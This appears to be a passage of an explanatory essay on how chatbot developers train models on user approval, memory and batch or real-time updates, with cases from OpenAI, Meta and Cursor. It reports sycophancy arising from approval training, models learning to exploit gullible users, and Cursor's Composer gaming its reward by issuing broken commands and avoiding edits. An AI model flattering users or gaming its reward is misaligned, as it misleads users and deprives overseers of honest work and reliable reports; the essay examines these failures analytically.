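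A privacy policy describes what a company may do with a chat, but not what it actually does. It rarely distinguishes between training a model to imitate a message, turning a rating into a reward, and training a safety classifier. The clearest evidence that companies train on approval comes from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and Meta's work on heart reactions. Meta tested versions trained on heart reactions with the public, but its paper does not establish whether its current assistant uses the method.

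Companies release new versions of the large assistants every few months. In May 2025, OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it a year earlier. For each update, the company tested many small changes separately, then combined them and tested the result.

### How memory adapts a chatbot to one person

Between updates, a chatbot can still adapt to one user through saved memories, which the software adds only to that user's conversations. Microsoft's developers promised that Tay would get smarter in how it spoke to each user, and saved memories achieve much of that.

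OpenAI puts the controls for memory and training in different parts of ChatGPT's settings. ChatGPT can remember that a user is vegetarian even if she has turned training off, and her conversations might be used to train the next version even if she has turned memory off. Temporary chats aren't used for either.

Memory also lets a chatbot serve people who want different things, which no single update can do. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,000 people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 60% seemed to prefer expert-level answers, while 24% seemed to prefer answers a beginner could follow. Training on everyone's average preference would disappoint the second group.

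The researchers, most of them at Meta, therefore had a language model summarise each person's past conversations in a short text, which they call a persona. They trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers with the persona in its input. Training changed the weights for everybody, but it taught the model how to follow a persona, and the persona supplies what is particular to each user. The simulations with gullible users showed that a model can also learn to exploit such personas.

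### A batch can be tested and withdrawn

Developers have given this reason for batch training. Meta's researchers warned against deploying a model trained on unexamined BlenderBot 3 conversations. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor, write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they test each update of their coding assistant because it may be worse than the last in unexpected ways.

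Computing power is a smaller obstacle to faster learning than one might expect. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's assistant on users' heart reactions, used 256 high-end chips to adjust a model with 70 billion weights roughly 10,000 times in one to two days, or once every 9 to 17 seconds. A company with enough chips could keep updating its chatbot throughout the day.

It takes much longer to find out whether a change is good. Meta's live test found a 9.7% rise in hearts, with a margin of error from 0.7% to 18.7%. A million answers from each version were barely enough to show that users liked the new version better, even on the measure it was trained to improve. Rarer effects, such as harm to a small group, would take even longer to detect.

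Testing in batch form did not stop OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic GPT-4o update, because its tests did not measure flattery. A different update schedule would not have fixed that. But because the update was a distinct version, OpenAI could replace it with the previous one in about a day. If the model had been changing continuously since March, with copies saved every hour, engineers would have had to decide which copy came before the flattery. Even with batches, they had some trouble finding a safe version, since the one they restored was probably sycophantic too.

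The advantages of batches explain why developers did not let chatbots change without review, but not why approval became so important in training, since developers can also collect people's words in batches, as Scatter Lab did for Lee Luda.

### Ratings choose among the model's own answers

A chatbot that imitated users would learn to repeat their insults, whereas one trained on ratings learns only which of its own answers to prefer. Han and colleagues had their model write four answers to each prompt, scored them with the reward models and trained it on the best one.

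Meta has documented the method and a good reason for it, since imitating users' messages made the small version of BlenderBot 3 worse. It is reasonable to infer that other companies prefer ratings for the same reason.

Researchers have also found ways to learn from users' words without copying them. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction, but 26.5% asked for another attempt and indicated what was wrong or missing, as in "Could you provide more details?" The researchers turned these requests into training examples:

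1. A language model reads the user's complaint and rewrites the answer that prompted it.
2. A reward model scores both answers with the user's persona in mind. The program discards the rewrite if it scores lower than the original.
3. A further filter removes examples of poor overall quality.
4. Training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely.

So the user's message works as a correction. To test the approach on reasoning, the researchers simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong but didn't supply the right one. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. They also found the filtering essential, because ordinary conversations contain many unhelpful remarks.

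In the WildChat experiments, the users had been replying to ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were training. Some of the users' complaints would therefore have been about faults the new answers didn't have.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and at MIT, describes a more direct method. Suppose someone asks what to pack for a weekend, gets an essay and replies, "Just a list, please." The program adds this reply to the model's input and recalculates how likely each word of an answer would be, as if the reply had come before the answer. Training then moves the original probabilities towards the new ones. Training on real conversations improved the models' scores on standard tests of following instructions, and the researchers report no loss of other abilities.

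Both methods could teach a chatbot to give in to users, even though neither imitates them. When a user replies "No, you're wrong" to a correct answer, the most natural rewrite may be an apology followed by the user's mistake. The filter used by Jin and colleagues would reject this rewrite only if the reward model scored the original answer higher, and a reward model that accounts for the user's tastes might not.

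The protection that ratings offer also has limits. A rating can carry content if an attacker first gets the model to write a falsehood and then approves of it. Even without an attack, selection can turn a rare habit into a common one. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain extravagant praise, and such an answer always gets the highest score. If the developer picks the best of four and the model learns to match the selected answers exactly, the share grows like this:

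| Round of training | Answers with extravagant praise |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 92% |

The habit grows more slowly in real training than in the calculation, because other rewards and the penalty for drifting from the old model both limit it. But the calculation shows why a model can still pick up the habit when it wrote every answer itself. A model trained on billions of sentences can occasionally produce almost anything, and training on approval makes the answers people approve of more frequent.

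### Approval is cheap, and it predicts who comes back

Developers openly value the free data that comes from real use. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' priorities. Jin and colleagues add that annotated datasets grow with the labelling budget, while the supply of conversations grows with the number of users.

Users' words are easier to collect than their ratings, because every conversation contains words and hardly any contain a heart. But ratings are easier to process, since a heart is already a number, whereas another model has to interpret a complaint. Until recently such models were not good enough, which may be why methods that learn from follow-up messages are appearing only now.

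Approval also predicts continued use, which companies care about. Han and colleagues give the link between hearts and continued use as one reason for choosing that signal. They also found that a ten-percentage-point higher share of thumbs-downs on the first day went with 7% lower odds of still using the assistant in the second week.

In the live test, pursuing this signal brought extra hearts mainly in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the assistant ended with a follow-up question about half as often. Answer length hardly changed, so users were not simply rewarding longer answers.

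The evidence of a commercial motive at OpenAI comes from journalists. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the New York Times investigation, links the company's emphasis on how often users return to the leadership of Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a post by the blogger ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal article on how the company trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, an approach staff called "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

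If that report is right, OpenAI valued users' choices because they reflected qualities that its tests of ability didn't measure. Some of those qualities, such as clarity and tact, are worth having. The claim that companies kept training on approval because it was profitable is still an inference, since a developer that cared only about being useful would also want to know what people liked.

### A slur is easier to see than flattery

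The company would not have kept a method that embarrassed it every day, even if the method served its commercial interests. Anyone who saw a screenshot of Tay praising Hitler could tell that something had gone wrong, but a reader can recognise flattery in an answer about a business plan only by knowing whether the plan is any good. Flattery is also harder to filter, because a list of forbidden words catches many slurs but cannot catch unearned praise.

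This explanation is also an inference. People noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update within hours, which seems to count against the explanation, but that update was an extreme case. The milder March version stayed in use until the April update, and OpenAI apparently restored it afterwards. People can mistake moderate flattery for good manners, and it counts as a success in an A/B test.

Meta's experiment is a small example of how this happens. The version with the lower weight on hearts also said goodbye more often than the baseline and was slightly less helpful. The researchers still classed it as free of visible reward hacking and called it a healthy balance, because it didn't repeat its goodbyes the way the other version did. That judgement may well have been right for Meta's purposes, but a developer who relies on visible failures to detect problems will tend to accept changes that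 people find pleasant.

The difference in visibility helps explain why training on approval survived its failures, but low cost and the link with retention better explain why companies adopted it.

### Privacy law explains less than it seems to

Privacy law may have done little to push developers from training on users' words to training on their ratings. King and colleagues list three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission made companies delete both the personal data they had trained on and the resulting algorithms, but by 2025 it had taken no such action against a large chatbot developer. The Korean rulings against Scatter Lab do show, however, that reusing private messages can be expensive.

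But the large developers did not stop training on messages. California's privacy law, which King and colleagues consider the strongest in the country, gives people rights such as having their data deleted, but it does not prohibit companies from collecting personal data. European law requires a legal basis for processing personal data, which can be consent, a contract or the company's legitimate interest. Collecting ratings also raises privacy concerns, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the conversation along with the rating.

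Privacy is a better reason to train in batches than to learn from ratings. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training, so with batches, someone who regrets telling Claude about an illness has until the next training run to delete the chat. If the model learned in real time, her words could affect the weights before she finished the conversation. Batches also leave time to remove personal details, such as the names, phone numbers and addresses that Microsoft says it strips out before training. This connection is an inference, because none of the companies gives privacy as its reason for using batches in the documents that describe these practices.

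Inspecting the data can itself compromise privacy, because the inspectors may be people. Google and OpenAI both use human reviewers, and Google keeps reviewed Gemini chats for three years by default, separated from the user's account. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contract workers who read chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one user from the material they received.

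### Retraining within hours

Cursor's products are the strongest evidence that some developers still learn from live users. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company releases new versions throughout the day and trains on which suggestions people accept.

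In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one −0.25, while showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so training teaches the model to stay silent when the chance is lower. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, and almost all of the improvement came from interrupting people less.

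Speed matters to Cursor because its training method calculates how to improve a model from samples of that model's own behaviour. Each adjustment changes the model slightly, so the old samples no longer match its behaviour exactly. Cursor therefore releases the new version and collects fresh responses, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, which writes and edits code. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs automated tests and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, 2.28% more of Composer's edits remained in users' code and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. The gains are modest, and Cursor reports no margin of error.

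Fast training also let Composer quickly learn to exploit flaws in its reward. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, avoiding the penalty. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

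Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are hard to sustain in live training, because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving" than a simulated test. This is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't, so a programmer who accepts a bad edit usually runs into the problem the same day. The argument does not carry over to personal advice. Someone who accepts bad advice about a quarrel with her sister may never connect it with the result, and so may reward the trick.

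Composer doesn't meet a strict definition of real-time learning because Cursor tests each version before releasing it. Tab may come closer, since Jain describes its frequent releases without mentioning a test before each one. The difference between batch training and real-time learning is partly one of degree. A five-hour cycle leaves time for automated tests, but not for a month of expert trials or for asking users later whether they regret a decision.

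It is therefore too strong to say that real-time learning was abandoned. Nobody has shown that Tay learned in real time, so the large developers may have had no established practice to give up. OpenAI and Meta describe updating their general assistants in batches, and Jain writes that most other providers release new models only every few months. But Cursor has cut the delay to hours in a field where users can check the results, and researchers are working on assistants that learn continually from conversation.

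Updating a general assistant on Cursor's five-hour schedule would be risky while flattery remains hard to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI needed about three days of public use to be sure that its update was behaving badly. At Cursor's pace, it could have released 14 more versions in that time, each trained partly on the approval of users who liked the previous one.
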